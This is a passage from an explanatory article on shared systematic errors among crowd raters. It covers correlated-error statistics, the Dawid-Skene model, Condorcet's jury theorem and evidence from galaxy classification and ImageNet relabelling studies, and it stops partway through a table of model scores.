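# Evidence of Shared Systematic Errors Among Crowd Raters

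## Why averaging removes some rater errors and not others

In crowd labelling, many people each judge some of a large set of items, such as photographs, social media posts, medical scans or pairs of chatbot answers. A rater (an annotator, crowd worker or volunteer) picks a label for each item from a fixed list or gives it a score. Researchers use the labels to train and test machine learning systems and to estimate quantities such as the share of hateful posts on a website. Because any single rater makes mistakes, projects often collect several labels per item and combine them, on the assumption that the raters' mistakes differ and cancel. This assumption fails when there is a shared systematic error, meaning that many raters make the same mistake on the same kind of item because of a common cause, such as a confusing interface or a misleading example in the instructions.

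The word "crowd" can refer to raters of any skill level. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) uses it for oncologists and lawyers as well as untrained workers, and in one of the paper's two datasets, the same five dentists checked thousands of dental X-rays for early decay.

### From several labels to one

An aggregation rule turns several raters' labels for an item into one. The simplest rule is majority vote for categories and the average for scores. Researchers can check the result against gold labels, which are answers treated as correct and usually supplied by experts. Gold labels are expensive, so many projects instead measure agreement, or how often raters give the same label. Raw agreement can be high just because one category dominates the dataset, so statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance. They take the form (A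 − C)/(1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on 90% of items and each puts 95% of items in the same category, C is 0.905 and their score is slightly below zero.

None of these statistics measures correctness. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that two raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing, and that on a yes/no task two raters who always give the wrong answer reach perfect chance-corrected agreement. They also describe a collection of texts, which one of them helped build, where raters marking names tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones, and this raised their agreement on wrong labels. Tests of AI systems against human labels have the same weakness because, as *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes, a model that repeats the humans' errors agrees with their labels.

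### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority vote treats all raters as equally good. The standard alternative is a model that Dawid and Skene developed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) to combine patient histories taken by several doctors when nobody knew the patient's true answers. The model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each possible label for each true label. For a yes/no question, the matrix reduces to two numbers, how often the rater says yes when the truth is yes and how often the rater says no when the truth is no.

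Given the matrices, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label. Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example in which category 1 covers 20% of items and category 2 covers 80%. Raters A and B choose category 1 for an item, and rater C chooses category 2. A chooses category 1 for 75% of the items that belong there and 40% of those that don't; for B the figures are 65% and 30%. C chooses category 2 for 80% of the items that belong there and 10% of those that don't. The weight for category 1 is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and for category 2 it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. Dividing each weight by their sum gives category 2 a probability of 89%, although two of the three raters chose category 1.

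Nobody knows the confusion matrices in advance, so a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM) estimates them. It starts from a guess at the true labels, often the majority vote. It calculates the matrices from this guess, uses them to revise the guess, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

Multiplying the raters' probabilities together, as in the example, is legitimate only under conditional independence. Write z for an item's true label and y₁, …, yₙ for the labels that n raters give it. The assumption is

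P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | z) = P(y₁ | z) × P(y₂ | z) × … × P(yₙ | z).

The model assumes that, given an item's true label, one rater's mistake doesn't help predict another's. It also requires, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, that a rater's response depend on an item only through its true label. Under this assumption, a blurred photograph of a dog would have to be as easy to label as a sharp one.

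Researchers still use this assumption even though it isn't literally true. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) acknowledges that the model simplifies reality but describes it as widely used in the field. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) makes the same assumption for people coding political speeches, and states explicitly that the coders' mistakes must not depend on the content of the text.

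An aggregation model that assumes raters err independently becomes overconfident when they don't. Suppose two categories are equally common, three raters are each right 80% of the time, and all three say yes. The model compares 0.8³ with 0.2³, which gives odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. If two of the raters copied the third, their answers add no evidence, and the real odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the aggregation model on nine language models that labelled 1,000 sentence pairs and tended to fail on the same ones. The aggregation model got 70.7% of the labels right, while a plain majority vote got 72.0%.

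Human data violate the assumption as well. Han and colleagues fitted the Dawid-Skene model to the dentists' ratings and to a set of crowd judgments about whether one sentence implies another. They then used each fitted model to simulate new datasets and compared the simulated vote counts with the real ones. The model failed this check. Versions that also gave each item its own difficulty passed, provided they kept separate accuracies for yes and no items. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) had earlier included item difficulty in a model for labelling images, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*. A difficulty term allows mistakes to cluster on particular items but doesn't explain why they cluster, and the labels alone often aren't enough to determine the reason.

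### What happens to an average

For numerical scores, a simple sum shows which errors survive. Let rater j's score for an item be

yⱼ = t + b + aⱼ + eⱼ,

where t is the true value, b is an offset that all the raters share, aⱼ is rater j's own lasting tendency to score high or low, and eⱼ is momentary noise from tiredness or a slip of the mouse. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split labelling errors along much the same lines.

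Averaging over n raters leaves t + b plus the averages of the aⱼ and the eⱼ. If the aⱼ and eⱼ are independent and centred on zero, their averages shrink towards zero as n grows. The offset b doesn't shrink. If everyone scores half a point too high, the mean of a thousand raters is still half a point too high, though it looks very precise.

The individual parts may also be related to one another. One item may pull most raters up and the next pull most of them down, so that there is no constant offset but the raters still err together. Suppose that each rater's individual error has variance s² and that any two raters' errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n such errors contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

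(s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r).

If each rater's error has variance s² and any two raters' errors have correlation r, the error of the average of n ratings has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent errors would give s²/n, so the n raters are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.2, ten raters are equivalent to about 3.6 independent raters, and a hundred to about 4.8. Adding more raters cannot raise this number above 1/r, which is 5 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this kind for sources with correlated errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

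Common training can severely limit how much bias averaging removes. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers twelve judges whose lasting biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgments cuts the independent noise to 29% of a single judge's, which makes the panel much more consistent. But it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, so the panel stays almost as biased as one member.

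Kohli's study gives a rough estimate of r among people. In its sentence-pair datasets, where each pair had 100 human labels, ten labels drawn at random for each pair carried as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli treated the majority label as correct, so the estimate measures how labels cluster around the majority and misses any error that most raters shared.

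It's easy to miss that r and b are different quantities. If all raters score half a point too high on every item and their remaining errors are unrelated, then r is zero, the effective number equals the actual number, and the answer is still wrong by half a point. The expected squared error of the average has both parts:

b² + (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r).

Li, Yu and Li (2026) make the same separation for panels of language models in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* Their measure of shared fluctuation excludes the average displacement from the human answers, which they add as a separate term. They also find that the effective number depends on the target. The same 32 models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 human labels by one measure and 4.2 to 6.5 by another.

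Both limits probably apply in an experiment reported in *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026). People estimated what share of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic. At least 50 members of the relevant group had already rated each of the 120 comments for themselves, so the estimates could be compared with the group's actual ratings. The estimates were too low on average. Averaging more of them reduced the error quickly at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

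### What happens to a majority vote

Category labels are combined by voting rather than averaging, but voting has a similar problem. The usual argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury theorems*, regard the conclusion about approaching certainty as false in almost all real applications.

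Let p be the chance that any one rater answers a yes/no question correctly. When p is below one half, Condorcet's jury theorem implies that adding independent raters makes the majority less likely to be right. The majority of three independent raters is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 3p² − 2p³. The formula for nine raters is longer but is derived the same way.

| Chance that one rater is right | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
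|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |

With 101 raters, accuracy in the bottom row falls to about 2%. Independence lowers accuracy here. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) notes that three identical voters are exactly as accurate as one, so three raters who copied each other would stay at 40%, while three independent ones would drop to 35%. When there are more than two labels, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. With 40%, it wins if the other votes scatter but loses if 45% of raters choose the same wrong label.

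Whether averaging removes errors therefore depends on how rater accuracy varies between items. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, for raters who are independent apart from some shared cause, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that the shared cause pushes individual accuracy below one half as the number of raters grows. If a shared cause lowers accuracy but leaves it above one half, the majority still converges on the right answer, but it takes more raters to get there.

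A low average correlation between raters' errors can hide a class of items that the crowd reliably gets wrong. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on nine items out of ten, and 40% of the time on the tenth, where something misleads them. Their overall accuracy is 76%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of nine raters would be right about 96% of the time. Instead it is right about 91% of the time, and adding more raters brings that figure to 90%, with nearly every misleading item wrong. Yet the correlation between two raters' errors across the whole dataset is only about 0.08.

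### Error and disagreement

When an item is hard, such as a blurred photograph or an ambiguous sentence, the votes scatter, and more raters help as long as the right label remains the most common choice. In a shared error, the item may be perfectly clear to a careful observer, but something draws raters to the same wrong label, sometimes unanimously. Copying also produces unanimity, but it doesn't require a common misunderstanding. One rater sees another's choice and follows it, right or wrong, and hiding the labels from other raters stops this.

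Two raters may understand a joke equally well and still disagree about whether it is offensive because their values differ. There is then no true value t to compare their answers with, and the average mainly reflects who took part. The wording of the question can change this. Raters answer "Do you find this comment toxic?" with their own view, whereas the people in Amin and colleagues' experiment had to estimate how a group would answer, and their estimates could be wrong.

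When ten raters split six to four, the item may be hard, it may have misled some of them, or they may fall into two camps with different standards. A unanimous vote could mean that the item is easy, that the raters share an error, or that they copied one another.

Chew and colleagues tried to separate mistakes from differences of interpretation by asking raters to judge their own work. Four people labelled each of 500 sentence pairs and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they reviewed the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher than on other items, but the odds that a rater later rejected their own label were about a third lower. The researchers classified items as ambiguous using the labelling patterns themselves, which probably inflates the first figure. Still,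 many of the labels counted as errors because they differ from the consensus seem to be considered interpretations that the rater would defend.

A label isn't an error just because it is in the minority, and a difference between two groups doesn't show which group is mistaken, or whether either is. Calling a label an error requires other evidence, most directly a known answer, such as a laboratory result or a count that someone can check. Expert gold labels also work for factual questions, though experts can share errors of their own. On questions of taste or values, expert labels only add the experts' opinion.

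A rater's contradictory labels are also evidence of error, even when nobody knows the right answer. If a rater prefers A to B and later, with the same material and instructions, prefers B to A, at least one of the choices doesn't reflect a stable judgment. A single reversal may be noise or a change of mind, but if many raters contradict themselves in the same direction, that suggests a shared systematic error.

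The remaining evidence is a change in labels caused by something irrelevant to the question. If moving a button from left to right changes how many people say that a photograph shows a dog, some of them were responding to the button's position. Random assignment makes this evidence convincing because it rules out a difference in the kinds of people who saw each layout. The change shows that the layout influenced the group, but not necessarily which individual labels are wrong. It can also be debatable whether a factor is irrelevant. For example, a speaker's identity may well affect whether a word is an insult.

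## How often crowds agree on a wrong answer

In datasets with gold labels, researchers can count how often the majority is wrong and check whether raters make mistakes on the same items. Some tasks show no sign of shared errors, but in one galaxy survey the majority of 20 volunteers disagreed with the reference answer on 23% of images.

### Seven yes/no tasks

Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, reanalysed seven public datasets in which crowd workers chose between two categories. They first checked whether a rater's accuracy depends on which category is correct. For each rater, they calculated the gap between the shares of correct answers in the two categories, then took the median gap across raters. Some gap would appear by chance, since many raters label only a few items. To find out how much, they ran a permutation test, shuffling the categories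 among the items 999 times and recalculating the median gap each time. The real gap was larger than in every shuffle in five datasets, and larger than in nearly all of them in the other two.

Their second test checked whether items with the same correct category differed in difficulty. They sorted the items in each category by the share of raters who got them right, split them into a harder and an easier half, and measured the difference in accuracy between the halves. Sorting creates some difference even if all the items are equally hard, so they again used a baseline, this time made by shuffling which answers belonged to which item. They ran 14 tests, one for each of two categories in seven datasets, and in ten of them the real difference was larger than the difference in every shuffle.

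| Task | Median accuracy gap between categories (points) | Typical gap after shuffling | Categories whose items differ in difficulty | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet positive? | 38.2 | 10.0 | One | Item difficulty (the two comparison methods disagreed) |
| Is the web page relevant to a search? | 36.4 | 16.6 | Both | Dawid-Skene |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 13.8 | 8.8 | One | Dawid-Skene |
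| Which event came first? | 8.5 | 6.1 | Neither | Dawid-Skene |
| Does the photograph show a certain bird? | 40.8 | 5.8 | Both | Item difficulty |
| Is the smile a Duchenne smile (one that involves the eyes)? | 23.8 | 7.9 | Both | Item difficulty |
| Is the film review sentence positive? | 6.5 | 4.9 | Both | Item difficulty |

The gap between categories is compatible with the Dawid-Skene model, whose confusion matrices give each rater a separate accuracy for each category. But the gap contradicts simpler models, common in theoretical work, that give each rater one constant chance of being right.

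The differences within a category contradict the Dawid-Skene model, which treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. But some of the differences were only slightly larger than in shuffled data. For relevant web pages, the easier half scored 34 points higher than the harder half, compared with a typical gap of 29 points in shuffled data. When Burrell and Schoenebeck fitted competing models, Dawid-Skene still performed best on three datasets. On the other four, the best model gave each item its own difficulty.

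These tests don't measure how often the majority is wrong. An item that 60% of raters get right is harder than one that 95% get right, but the majority is correct on both.

Burrell and Schoenebeck also looked for expert raters within the crowd, since some aggregation methods try to find them and give their votes more weight. In most datasets, the most reliable raters were only a little more accurate than the typical rater. The exception was the bird photographs, which had a distinct cluster of better raters. For most of these tasks, then, looking for experts would probably do little to correct a mistake that typical raters share.

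### Confusions that many raters share

When a task has more than two labels, researchers can also check whether raters choose the same wrong one. *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (Chu, Ma and Wang, 2021) examines two datasets from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, raters sorted 1,000 photographs into eight kinds of scene; 61.0% of raters labelled "street" as "inside city", and 44.1% labelled "open country" as "forest". In the second, raters sorted 700 music clips into ten genres, and 63.6% of raters labelled "metal" as "rock".

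These figures are the share of raters who made a given confusion, not the share of labels that were wrong. Someone who mislabelled one street and got ten others right would presumably count, so the figures don't show that most street photographs ended up with the wrong label. Photographs had an average of only 2.5 labels and clips 4.2, so a majority vote often rested on two or three people. The categories also overlap. Most streets are inside a city, and many listeners consider metal a kind of rock, so some of these raters may have chosen a defensible answer that the gold label didn't allow.

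Chu and colleagues built a model that separates common from individual confusion. Each rater has an individual confusion matrix, as in Dawid-Skene, and all raters also share a common one. If an item's true label is z, the chance that a rater gives it the label y is

w × C(z, y) + (1 − w) × R(z, y),

where C is the common matrix, R is the rater's own matrix, and w is the chance that the common one applies. A neural network estimates w for each pair of rater and item. For a tiny bird against the sky, which anyone might take for an airplane, w should be high. The model learns all this together with a classifier that predicts the true label from the photograph or the music, so it doesn't need gold labels for the items it trains on. The two kinds of matrix could end up almost identical, which would make it impossible to attribute a mistake to either, so the training procedure penalises similarity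 between them.

The resulting classifier labelled 87.1% of new photographs correctly, compared with 85.3% for the best competing method and 79.8% for a classifier trained on majority votes. For music, the corresponding figures were 84.1%, 81.9% and 72.5%. The improvement was largest where raters confused the same categories, as with open country, where accuracy was 67%, compared with 54% for the best competitor. Without the penalty for similar matrices, overall accuracy fell by one to two percentage points.

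### Galaxies that the majority got wrong

In the citizen science project Galaxy Zoo 2, volunteers classified telescope images of galaxies. It gives a more direct count of wrong majorities because many people labelled each item. Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015), in *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, studied the opening question, which asks whether the object is smooth, a disk or an artifact. They had 2.5 million labels from 46,000 volunteers for 91,000 galaxies. The majority answer from 20 volunteers differed from the reference answer on 23% of tasks. By comparison, if 21 independent raters were each right 70% of the time on a yes/no question, their majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time.

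The Dawid-Skene model and three others that did not use the galaxy's properties became less accurate when the number of labels per galaxy rose above three. This would be expected if the extra volunteers repeated the same mistakes and the models counted each repetition as new evidence.

Kamar and colleagues modelled the volunteers' errors in several ways. Their population-wide model uses one confusion matrix for everyone, which makes sense when each person contributes few labels. In samples of 1,000 galaxies with 20 labels each, the average volunteer supplied 3.5 labels, far too few to estimate a personal matrix. A hybrid model combines the population-wide matrix with a personal one, giving the personal one more weight for volunteers who labelled a lot. But both models treat every smooth galaxy as equally likely to be mistaken for a disk.

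The task-dependent model drops this assumption. It calculates a separate confusion matrix for each galaxy from 52 measurements, such as size, that software had extracted from the images. For galaxy i and true class c, the chances of each possible label are

softmax(xᵢΩ_c + ε_c),

where xᵢ is the list of measurements, Ω_c holds the weights that the model learns for them, ε_c is a baseline, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to one.

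A model of this kind can overrule a majority. Suppose that for galaxies of a certain size, volunteers label 90% of true disks as disks, but also 60% of smooth galaxies. A vote of 12 to 8 for "disk" is then strong evidence that the galaxy is smooth, because a true disk would have received more votes.

A model can learn such a pattern only from reference answers that show where the majority is wrong. Kamar and colleagues split each sample in half, supplied reference answers for some or all of the first half, and tested the models on the second. Once they had some reference answers, the task-dependent models did better than the rest. In one run with 1,000 galaxies and reference answers for the whole training half, majority vote was right on 76% of the test galaxies and the task-dependent hybrid on 94%. The hybrid corrected three quarters of the majority's mistakes and got only one galaxy wrong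 that the majority had right. In smaller experiments, getting reference answers for the galaxies with the least certain predictions raised accuracy faster than choosing galaxies at random.

The 23% depends on the correction used to produce the reference answers being right. Astronomers had compared some of the volunteers' labels with expert ones, found three image measurements that went with biased answers, and written a procedure to correct the labels. (They found a different bias by showing volunteers mirrored images.) The task-dependent model had access to the same three measurements, so part of its gain may come from learning to imitate the correction, although the model has a different mathematical form.

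### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on vision often measures shared errors with error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. If two people are each right 72% of the time and err independently, they will be both right or both wrong on 60% of items. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) explains that kappa is zero at that level of overlap. Kappa is one when two people err on exactly the same items.

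*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to interpret intermediate kappa values. For two equally accurate raters, kappa would be 0.4 if one copied 40% of the other's answers and answered the rest independently. This interpretation doesn't hold when their accuracies differ. The paper also recommends at least 1,000 answers per rater, because small samples give unstable values.

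In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 100 people online answer questions about images, choosing between two answers each time. They compared each person's pattern of right and wrong answers with that of the majority of the others. When people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, agreement (kappa) averaged 0.37 and accuracy was 67%. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, kappa rose to 0.63 and accuracy to 81%. They made fewer mistakes under these better conditions, but the remaining mistakes fell more often on the same items. Kappa would probably be lower between two individuals, because a majority's answers vary less than one person's. Each participant answered only about 60 questions per condition.

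Even with unlimited viewing time, the majority was wrong on at least 71 of the 960 questions. Most of these came from collections of images with small or distant details. On the questions the majority got wrong, only about 70% of participants gave the same answer. When six people guess between two answers and a majority happens to be wrong, that majority averages about 73% of the group. So most of these wrong majorities look like guesses about things people couldn't see, which can happen without a shared misunderstanding.

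Unanimous errors are much less likely to come from guessing. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), six crowd workers sorted comments by the aspect of quality they concerned, such as security. In the phase with the worst result, labels that all six agreed on matched the gold standard only 84.7% of the time. Six independent raters who were each right just 60% of the time on a choice between two equally common categories would be right 92% of the time when they all agreed.

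### Whether the reference answers are at fault

Conflicts with the gold label count as the crowd's mistakes in all these figures, but sometimes the gold label is wrong. Burrell and Schoenebeck acknowledge that they assume their gold labels are reliable. They also left out a dataset that had gold labels only for items on which the workers were unanimous. That dataset would have been a poor basis for studying how workers err.

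Kang and colleagues' results are harder to explain by errors in the answer key. On one of their questions, all five people who had unlimited time chose the official answer, but only one of the six who glimpsed the image did. Both groups were scored against the same key, so an error in it can't explain the difference. On another 18 questions, all eleven of the stronger AI models chose the official answer, while at most half of the people with unlimited time did. Half of these questions came from a benchmark about small details in large images. It's more likely that people couldn't make out the object on their screens than that the models and the key were all wrong.

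Raters' explanations can also help identify errors. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares crowd workers' verdicts on public statements with those of professional fact-checkers, and reviews the reasons workers gave for their verdicts on the statements they most often misjudged. In the later batches, most errors came from people answering at random. Other errors depended on the statement. For some statements, workers had found information that covered only part of the claim, which readers can recognise as a mistake even if they don't trust the fact-checkers on everything.

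Many simple tasks show little sign of shared errors. In the event-ordering data, Burrell and Schoenebeck found no evidence that items within a category differed in difficulty. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence of aggregation methods with their accuracy on 39 human datasets. On average, majority vote was underconfident, meaning that a label with 80% of the votes was right more than 80% of the time.

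The Dawid-Skene model was overconfident, with an average gap of 13.6 points between confidence and accuracy. Correlated errors would produce this, but so would other faults in the model, and Singer and colleagues didn't test for dependence between raters. The gap was only 6.8 points on the sentence-implication data, where Burrell and Schoenebeck had found that Dawid-Skene fitted best.

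## How the labelling interface produced errors in ImageNet

ImageNet contains millions of photographs, each labelled with a noun such as "whippet" or "water jug". Crowd workers checked the labels, and a version with 1,000 classes became the standard test of image-recognition software. Many of its labels are wrong or incomplete, and later studies traced part of the problem to the question raters were asked. Each rater saw one proposed label and could accept or reject it, but could not suggest a better one.

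### From a search query to a label

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took ImageNet's classes from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy, in which a whippet is a kind of dog. They entered the names of each class into several image search engines, added words from the class above it ("whippet dog"), and repeated the searches in other languages, including Chinese and Spanish. This produced an average of over 10,000 candidate photographs per class. Only about 10% of image search results at the time showed what the searcher wanted, so the team needed people to sort the candidates.

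Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a set of candidate photographs for one class, with its definition and a link to Wikipedia. They selected every photograph that contained an object of that class, even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Each photograph already had a label from the search that found it, so raters could only keep a result for "quill" as a quill or throw it out.

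A photograph stayed in ImageNet if it won a convincing majority, and the number of votes required depended on the class. Deng and colleagues first collected at least ten votes on each photograph in a random sample from the class. They used these to estimate how likely a photograph was to be correct given any smaller set of votes. Two yes votes and no objections gave 97% confidence for "cat", but only 83% for "Burmese cat", so Burmese cats needed more votes. This is a sensible way to deal with raters who disagree, but a mistake that most raters shared would have looked like a consensus in the sample too, because the sample votes answered the same question as all the later ones.

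The team also had a separate group check a sample of 80 classes, and on average 99.7% of the photographs passed. Because the second group judged the same proposed labels, it could easily have repeated the first group's mistakes.

From 2010, an annual competition used the labels for a harder task. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain that the organisers chose 1,000 classes, none of which was a subcategory of another in WordNet. They collected new test photographs with much the same procedure and gave each one a single correct label. The raters had only confirmed that a photograph contained, say, a quill, but the competition treated this as if they had picked the photograph's class from all 1,000. Few people could make that choice directly, and two who trained for it still had error rates of 5.1% and 12.0%.

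### Why raters accept the same wrong label

A rater who never sees the other classes can't know how fine a distinction the label requires. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier. A rater who sees a long-haired dog under the heading "Lhasa" may reasonably select it, unaware that several similar breeds have their own classes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, call the question put to raters "somewhat leading".

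Every rater sees the same suggestion and lacks the same information, so they err in the same direction. If 70% of people would accept a certain photograph of the wrong breed, Condorcet's theorem implies that extra independent votes make the wrong label more likely to enter the dataset.

Some photographs went through this check twice, under different labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) compared images pixel by pixel and found that 797 of the 50,000 photographs in the validation set also appear in the training set, always with a different label. Researchers normally use the validation set for testing because the labels of the official test set are secret. ImageNet's builders had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not across classes. Some of these photographs presumably show two objects, which would make both labels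 right, so 797 isn't a count of errors. Still, the check often let two labels through for the same picture.

The class "tiger cat" contains a clearer mistake. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, but many photographs in the class show tigers, which have their own class. An image-recognition model identified 24% of the training photographs in "tiger cat" as tigers, and Kisel and colleagues consider this a fair estimate. So many raters are unlikely to have mistaken a tiger for a house cat. Tigers fit the definition the raters were reading, and the interface didn't show them that tigers had a separate class.

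### Changing the question

Tsipras and colleagues tested ImageNet's original yes-or-no question by asking it about many labels for the same photograph. They drew 10,000 photographs from the validation set, ten per class. Ten image-recognition models each supplied their five most likely labels for every photograph, and the researchers added the official one, which gave about 14 different labels per photograph. For each label, nine raters viewed a grid of 48 photographs and selected the ones that contained the object it named.

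For nearly 40% of the photographs, raters chose another label at least as often as the official one, and for more than 70%, they chose another label at least half as often. Even when a photograph showed a single object, raters often accepted as many as ten classes for it.

The 40% includes photographs that show several objects and photographs from classes that mean the same thing, so it isn't an error rate. It may also be somewhat too high. All these photographs entered ImageNet by winning a vote for their official label, some of them partly by luck, so a fresh vote would tend to give that label less support. Tsipras and colleagues checked for this effect by repeating the analysis with five raters instead of nine, which should have made it stronger, but the results barely changed.

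The other possible reason is the researchers' quality control. Every grid included at least five official examples of the class, and the researchers discarded a rater's answers if the rater had selected fewer than 40% of these. This removed raters who selected too few photographs, but a rater who selected every photograph would have passed. The remaining raters may therefore have been unusually willing to select a photograph.

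The researchers then showed raters several labels at once. They first excluded photographs whose official label was clearly the most popular, along with 150 that nobody had matched to their official label, which left 6,761. Nine raters saw each remaining photograph with a short list of its most popular labels, marked one label for every distinct object, and identified the main object.

Raters now chose far fewer different labels for the main object, although they were no more expert than before. Some of this drop was inevitable, because each rater now had to pick one label, whereas in the grids a rater could accept every label. But if raters had been unable to tell the labels apart, their choices would have scattered across the list. The drop suggests that they often could tell the labels apart once they saw them side by side, so at least part of the confusion came from the original question.

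The second stage also showed how often one label is too few. Of the 10,000 photographs, 2,156 contained objects from more than one class, and in 650 of these most raters picked a main object other than the one named by the official label. In some photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, the most prominent thing is the soldier's uniform, which has its own class. The original raters were right that these photographs contained a pickelhaube, and the error comes from treating their answer as a description of the whole picture.

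When raters accept both of two similar labels for a photograph, the label it gets effectively depends on which search returned it. Image-recognition models could still separate some of these pairs, probably because the searches had returned different pictures for each class. For other pairs, no model did much better than chance, which suggests that the searches had mixed the classes and the raters hadn't sorted them out. The task sometimes made sorting impossible. For example, raters received overlapping Wikipedia links for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer".

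### One photograph in both interfaces

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) worked on the same problem at the same time in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, using the whole validation set. One of their examples is a photograph of a feather boa officially labelled "quill".

In the original interface, a photograph of a feather boa that turns up in a search for "quill" appears in a grid with other candidates for that class. The rater reads the definition, looks for a quill and sees feathers, but the page doesn't mention feather boas. If enough raters select the photograph, it enters ImageNet as a quill, and their agreement counts as evidence for the label.

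In Beyer and colleagues' interface, the rater sees the photograph by itself, beside a list of up to eight labels. The list includes the official label and others that image-recognition models have proposed. The rater answers yes, no or maybe to each label, and should say yes or no only when 95% sure. "Quill" now appears alongside "feather boa", which is obviously the better description. After five raters had answered, "feather boa" was the only label left. The raters could have said yes to both labels, so seeing the alternative was apparently enough to correct the error.

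Beyer and colleagues used the Dawid-Skene model to combine the five raters' answers, which left 46,837 photographs with at least one label. The official ImageNet label was among these new labels for 90.0% of the photographs. Two existing models that had learned from ImageNet's labels did slightly better, with predictions among the new labels for just over 90.5%.

This procedure could miss errors that the models had also learned. To save work, the researchers kept the official label without human review when all six of the models they used for suggestions agreed with it. That applied to about half the validation set. If the models had learned from the training photographs to label some tigers "tiger cat", their agreement could leave that mistake uncorrected in the validation set.

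### When raters can't tell the classes apart

Showing labels side by side helps only if raters know how they differ. Beyer and colleagues found that their raters often made mistakes on closely related animals. For photographs with an animal label, the team therefore counted the official label as a sixth vote, reasoning that the original searches had drawn on expert websites.

The searches could be badly wrong too. Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel the validation photographs in four classes of weasel-like animals, with 50 photographs in each. The official label was right for 68% of the photographs labelled mink, 44% of those labelled weasel, 32% of those labelled polecat and only 2% of those labelled black-footed ferret. Most of the others in that last class were domestic ferrets, which have no ImageNet class, so no label on a list of alternatives would have been right for them. A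 list would also have done little to help raters who couldn't tell these animals apart.

Kisel and colleagues also compared four earlier relabelling studies. Of the photographs in the validation set, 57% appeared in more than one study, but all the studies agreed on only 33% of the set. Some of this disagreement comes from different rules, such as how to label a photograph with several objects. Still, no single set of corrections can serve as an undisputed answer key.

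### The 2026 re-annotation

For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the entire validation set and called the result ReImageNet. They trained seven raters themselves instead of using an anonymous crowd. The paper comes from the same research group in Prague as the 2024 review, so the two aren't independent.

The classes were sorted into 97 groups of related classes, so that a rater would see easily confused ones together. Before labelling, the rater looked through the photographs in each class and wrote a working definition of it. The rater then drew a box around each object that stood out and gave the object one or more labels.

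About 12% of the official labels were wrong. A third of the photographs (33.3%) had several valid labels, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. According to the published counts, the 12% includes this last group, so about 8% of photographs had at least one valid class but the wrong label. The official label was right for 91.4% of photographs with at least one valid class. This is close to Beyer and colleagues' 90.0%, although the two studies may have rejected different labels.

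The share of photographs with several labels depends on how hard the raters look. Earlier studies had put the share between 11% and 22%. Volkov and colleagues first asked raters to label every visible object, but the results depended on how willing each rater was to zoom in on tiny details, so they changed the rule to cover only objects that a viewer notices right away.

The new labels changed some models' scores much more than others'. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are general-purpose language models that accept images, and SigLIP2-g was trained to match images with text. EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02 are classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels. The last column covers the 2,763 photographs whose only valid label under the new scheme differs from the official one.

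| Model | Score on official labels | Score on new labels | Score on new labels where the official one was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
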